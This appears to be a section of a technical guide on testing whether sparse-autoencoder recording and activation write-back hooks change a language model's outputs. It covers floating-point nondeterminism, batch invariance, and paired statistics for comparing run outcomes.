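| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature was active at this token | A recording |
| The feature is more common in wrong answers | Recordings of many runs |
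| The SAE missed a certain share of this activation | A recording that includes x |
| The feature influenced this answer | An error-preserving edit |
| The model didn't use this information | Edits that also rule out other features and the error term |
| The SAE's features are enough to produce this behaviour | Replacement write-back |

The last three claims need a run with altered activations, but it doesn't have to be the run under study. A researcher can let the model write its answer undisturbed, then replay the transcript up to the token in question, generate from there with and without the edit, and compare the two continuations. With sampling, the researcher needs to compare many continuations of each kind or use the same random numbers for both.

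Robot experiments also require restoring the state of the world. A simulator can restart from a saved state, but with a physical arm someone has to put the objects back by hand, so a difference in the outcome may come from their positions instead of the edit.

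## Testing whether observed and unobserved runs match

A hook that copies x and returns nothing does not change the model's formulas. But attaching it may change how the computer rounds numbers, and even two runs without a hook can produce different texts. To show that recording left a run unchanged, a researcher first has to measure how much unobserved runs differ from each other.

### Why identical runs can differ

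Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits of each number, while float16 keeps 11 and float32 keeps 24. The computer rounds the result of each addition to a number the format can hold, so a total can depend on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the total in bfloat16. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. In float32, both orders give the same result.

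A transformer adds thousands of products for each number it computes, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides these sums among its cores. Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to parallel threads doing their work in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, pointing out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same bits, because the operations in a normal forward pass add in a fixed order. That order can change with the batch size, the number of texts processed together. An inference server batches requests that arrive at about the same time, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues varied batch size and hardware, so their results fit this explanation too.

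Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely token). This produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in every run, then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs would match less than 8% of the time. With batch-invariant operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

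Number format also affects whether runs match. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same GPU in bfloat16 and float16. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit, but most outputs differed between formats.

| Study | Model and task | What varied | Greedy outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-235B, one prompt | Batch size on a server | 80 different texts in 1,000 runs |
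| Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths, bfloat16 | GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size | Over 90% of problems differed |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same in float32 | The same | 2.2% of problems differed |
| Du and colleagues | TinyLlama-1.1B, maths and code | bfloat16 or float16 | 59–70% of prompts differed |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | bfloat16 or float16 | 82% of prompts differed |

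Yuan and colleagues compared 12 settings and counted a problem as different if any two settings disagreed, so a single pair of runs would differ less often.

A rounding difference changes the top token only if it is large enough to overcome that token's lead over a competitor. Du and colleagues measured this lead in TinyLlama. Where two outputs first diverged, the top two tokens were exactly tied in 30 of 59 cases. In outputs that stayed the same, the top token usually led by several points. The rounding errors in the model's layers were about equally large in both groups, so the near-ties mattered more than the size of the error.

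### How recording changes the arithmetic

Researchers often record attention weights (how much each token takes from each earlier one). According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, basic attention builds the full matrix of weights in memory, while faster implementations rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. A program that returns the weights may therefore need a different implementation. Older documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, in *[`BERT`] Add support for sdpa*, says that requesting attention weights makes the library fall back from PyTorch's fast attention to a slower version. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that its attention implementations add numbers in different orders and their results need not match bit for bit.

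At one point, requesting attention outputs could cause an error larger than rounding error. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrects a fault in the attention mask, which normally keeps each token from attending to later ones. The developers also fixed several other models that had copied the code and added tests that compare the outputs of both implementations.

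In vLLM, recording activations changes the server's setup. Recording uses vLLM's system for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. vLLM creates a dummy draft model that stores the activations it receives in its own cache. The sample code in vLLM's *extract hidden states* also turns off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. Thinking Machines Lab notes that how a server splits a text can change the order of the sums in attention. Rounding may therefore differ for the same prompt when recording is on, although nothing writes to the main model's activations.

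Compilation is another possible cause. A compiler can combine many small operations into larger ones, which changes where rounding happens, and researchers often switch it off so that their Python hooks will run. Compilation can also interfere with batch-invariant operations. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, monishver11 describes a vLLM test that compares greedy outputs when the model checks four tokens at a time with outputs when it processes one. On one type of GPU the two sometimes differed despite the batch-invariant setting, and a follow-up report links this to compilation and CUDA graphs, a way of launching many GPU operations at once. The failures were intermittent, so one passing comparison would not have ruled them out.

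Recording activations also takes up memory, so a researcher may reduce the batch size. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that one result from a batched matrix multiplication may not match the same multiplication done alone. Loading the model in float32 to suit the SAE also changes the rounding throughout the model.

A researcher can prevent many of these differences by using the same GPU, software version, batch and number format, and explicitly choosing one attention implementation. PyTorch also has a setting that requires deterministic algorithms, but it only makes repeated runs of the same calculation agree. When Du and colleagues turned it on, the same number of bfloat16 and float16 outputs differed as before.

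On a server, batch invariance keeps other requests from affecting a text's result. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees matching results only on the same hardware and software version. Batch invariance also slows inference. Thinking Machines Lab's test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang, another inference server.

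### When adding the error back is not exact

Adding the error e = x − x̂ back to the reconstruction x̂ recovers the original activation x in exact arithmetic, but it may not in bfloat16. For example, if a coordinate has x = 0.30078125 and x̂ = 4, the exact error is −3.69921875. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers with magnitudes between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so the computer stores −3.703125. Adding this to 4 gives 0.296875, which differs from x by 1.3% even though nobody edited a feature.

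The subtraction is exact if x̂ has the same sign as x and lies within a factor of two of it. Both numbers are then whole multiples of the spacing around the smaller one, so their difference is too. The difference is no larger than the smaller number, so the format has enough digits to store it. For example, with x̂ = 0.5, e is exactly −0.19921875 and the sum returns x.

Reconstructions often fall outside this range, because many coordinates of x are close to zero. Suppose x and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, and e has 20% of the variance of x. Then x̂ falls outside the range for about 37% of coordinates. The sum will still be right for some of these coordinates, but this isn't guaranteed for any of them.

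Computing Dec(z′) − Dec(z) first avoids the problem, because if no feature has changed, the two decoded vectors cancel exactly. The order matters here too, since adding Dec(z′) to x before subtracting Dec(z) gives 0.3125 in the example. A hook can also return nothing when there is no edit to make.

### The test in steps

The researcher first runs the model unobserved, with its usual settings. They then add one part of the instrumentation at a time and compare each new run with the first, using the same prompts.

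| Step | Run | What it means if a difference first appears here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second unobserved run | The model's runs vary by themselves. The size of the difference is the noise floor. |
| 2 | Empty hook | Attaching a hook, or the settings it needs, changed the compilation, the batching or the attention implementation. |
| 3 | Hook that records x | The hook returned a value by mistake, or recording forced a smaller batch or another implementation. |
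| 4 | Hook that records and encodes x | The SAE code modified x in place, changed a global precision setting or used up random numbers. |
| 5 | Hook that writes x back unchanged | The write is faulty. It may convert x to another format or put it at the wrong token. |
| 6 | Hook that writes x̂ + e | Rounding changed the sum, or the program computes e incorrectly. |
| 7 | Hook that writes x̂ | The model depends on the missing error term. |

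If the researcher also turns off compilation for the first run, the test can no longer detect the effect of turning it off. A match would show only that the hook doesn't change the uncompiled model's behaviour. If a difference appears at step 2, a run with the new settings but no hook can separate the effect of the settings from that of the hook.

Step 7 also checks the test itself. Writing back x̂ normally changes the scores at least slightly, so a perfect match in this step is suspicious. The hook may never have run, the library may have added the error term to x̂, or the same hook may still have been attached during the baseline run.

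Each step needs a forward pass over a fixed text and then a generated output. Both runs read the same fixed text, so any difference in scores must come from the computation. Generation can reveal faults that a single pass misses, such as a hook that works on the prompt but mishandles the tokens generated one at a time after it.

If repeated unobserved runs match exactly, any difference that appears after attaching a hook needs an explanation. If they don't match, the researcher needs several unobserved runs to see how much they vary. On Thinking Machines Lab's ordinary server, a change in the text after attaching a hook would be almost no evidence that the hook caused it, because over 92% of pairs of unobserved runs would differ as well.

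If none of 300 independently chosen prompts shows a difference, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 1% (with 95% confidence). That many prompts would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, so testing it requires including prompts where it occurs.

### What to report

The strictest measure is the largest logit difference between the two runs, over all vocabulary tokens and positions. If it is zero, greedy decoding chooses the same token in both runs. If it is D, the top token stays the same wherever it leads by more than 2D, because at worst its score falls by D and a competitor's rises by D. Du and colleagues note that this bound is safe but loose, since the largest differences rarely fall on the top two candidates.

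KL divergence and top-token agreement on the fixed text measure how far the predictions moved. Reporting the largest KL as well as the average helps, because averaging over thousands of small changes can hide a large one.

For generated text, the position of the first differing token shows how long the two runs matched. In most of Du and colleagues' models, the median was between 34 and 50 tokens. The report should also give the share of outputs that never differed, because a median computed only from outputs that did differ excludes them. Tokens after the first difference are less informative because the two runs are then continuing different texts.

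Two runs can produce different text and still reach the same outcome. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote code in bfloat16 and float16, only 26.2% of the outputs were identical, but the programs passed or failed the same tests on 97.6% of problems. On 100 maths problems, the same model's answers changed between right and wrong in 19 cases. Nine were right only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16, so accuracy moved by one point, from 27% to 28%. Benchmark totals like those for Phi-3 Mini could hide many such changes, so the report should count outcomes in pairs and give an interval for the difference.

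### Greedy decoding and sampling

With greedy decoding, one output per prompt is enough to check for a match, as long as repeated unobserved runs match exactly. With sampling, even unobserved runs usually differ from each other, but the researcher can compare the logits on a fixed text. To compare outcomes, the researcher can measure success rates over many samples or give both runs the same random numbers.

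Suppose the program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one per token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. It draws a random number and picks the token whose slice contains it. If three tokens have probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) in one run and (0.49, 0.41, 0.1) in the other, and both runs use the same random number, they pick different tokens only if it falls between 0.49 and 0.5, which happens 1% of the time. With separate random numbers, they pick different tokens 58% of the time.

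Sharing a seed starts both runs with the same sequence of random numbers, but their samples can still differ. If the token probabilities change slightly, the same random number can select a different token. If the SAE code also draws a random number, every later draw shifts by one place. In a batch, an output that ends early can also shift the draws for the others, depending on how the program assigns the numbers. PyTorch guarantees the same sequence only in the same environment and with all other sources of nondeterminism removed.

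vLLM uses seed 0 by default, so restarting it may reproduce the same samples. A researcher who counts these repeated samples as independent runs will underestimate the noise.

Averaging over samples reduces the noise but may not remove it. Yuan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer 30 competition problems 16 times each under each of six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. In bfloat16, the average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the combinations. They attribute most such variation to limited precision, but sampling alone can cause a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 480 answers. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, though it shows that a 2-point difference between two averages of this size would be weak evidence that a hook changed anything.

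### Counting changed outcomes

Suppose a researcher runs 500 tasks once without a hook and once with the reconstruction written back. These counts are invented:

| | Success with write-back | Failure with write-back |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a hook | 340 | 35 |
| Failure without a hook | 25 | 100 |

The success rate falls from 75% to 73%, but 60 tasks, or 12%, have a different outcome. Only these 60 tasks show the direction of the change. Let b be the number that succeeded only without the hook, c the number that succeeded only with it, and n the number of pairs. Then

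difference = (c − b) / n = (25 − 35) / 500 = −2.0 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n ≈ 1.55 points

The 95% interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −5.0 to +1.0 points. The data are consistent with no effect on the success rate and also with a 5-point drop. Treating the runs as two unrelated groups would give a wider interval, from −7.4 to +3.4, because most tasks had the same outcome in both runs.

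Du and colleagues tested whether recomputing the final scores in float32 at near-ties reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 600 maths problems. The model solved 34 problems only without the recomputation and 30 only with it. Their reported interval for the change in accuracy, −4.3 to +2.9 percentage points, matches the formula for unrelated groups, whereas the paired formula gives −3.3 to +1.9.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of d at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

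n = 7.85 · s / d²

pairs, where s is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction. For a 2-point change, d is 0.02.

| Tasks with a changed outcome | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | about 800 |
| 12%, as in the invented example | about 2,400 |
| 19%, as in Qwen2.5-3B's maths answers | about 3,700 |
| 38.5%, if the two runs were unrelated | about 7,600 |

Each pair takes two runs, so the invented example would need about 4,800 runs. Several samples from one task don't count as separate tasks, because their outcomes tend to be similar.

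A non-significant difference doesn't show that the runs match. To claim that write-back changes the success rate by less than 2 points, the researcher needs a confidence interval for the change, conventionally 90%, that lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. If the true success rate doesn't change and 12% of outcomes differ, the researcher needs about 2,600 pairs for an 80% chance of showing this. The researcher should also count how many outcomes differ between two unobserved runs. If 12% differ there too, the 60 changed tasks are no evidence that write-back had an effect.

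Jin and colleagues' robot experiments used 400 rollouts per condition. If success with write-back were independent of success without it, a policy that succeeds 96.8% of the time would get different outcomes in about 6% of paired runs, and detecting a 2-point change would take about 1,200 pairs. The small differences they found for π0.5 therefore don't rule out a real change of that size.
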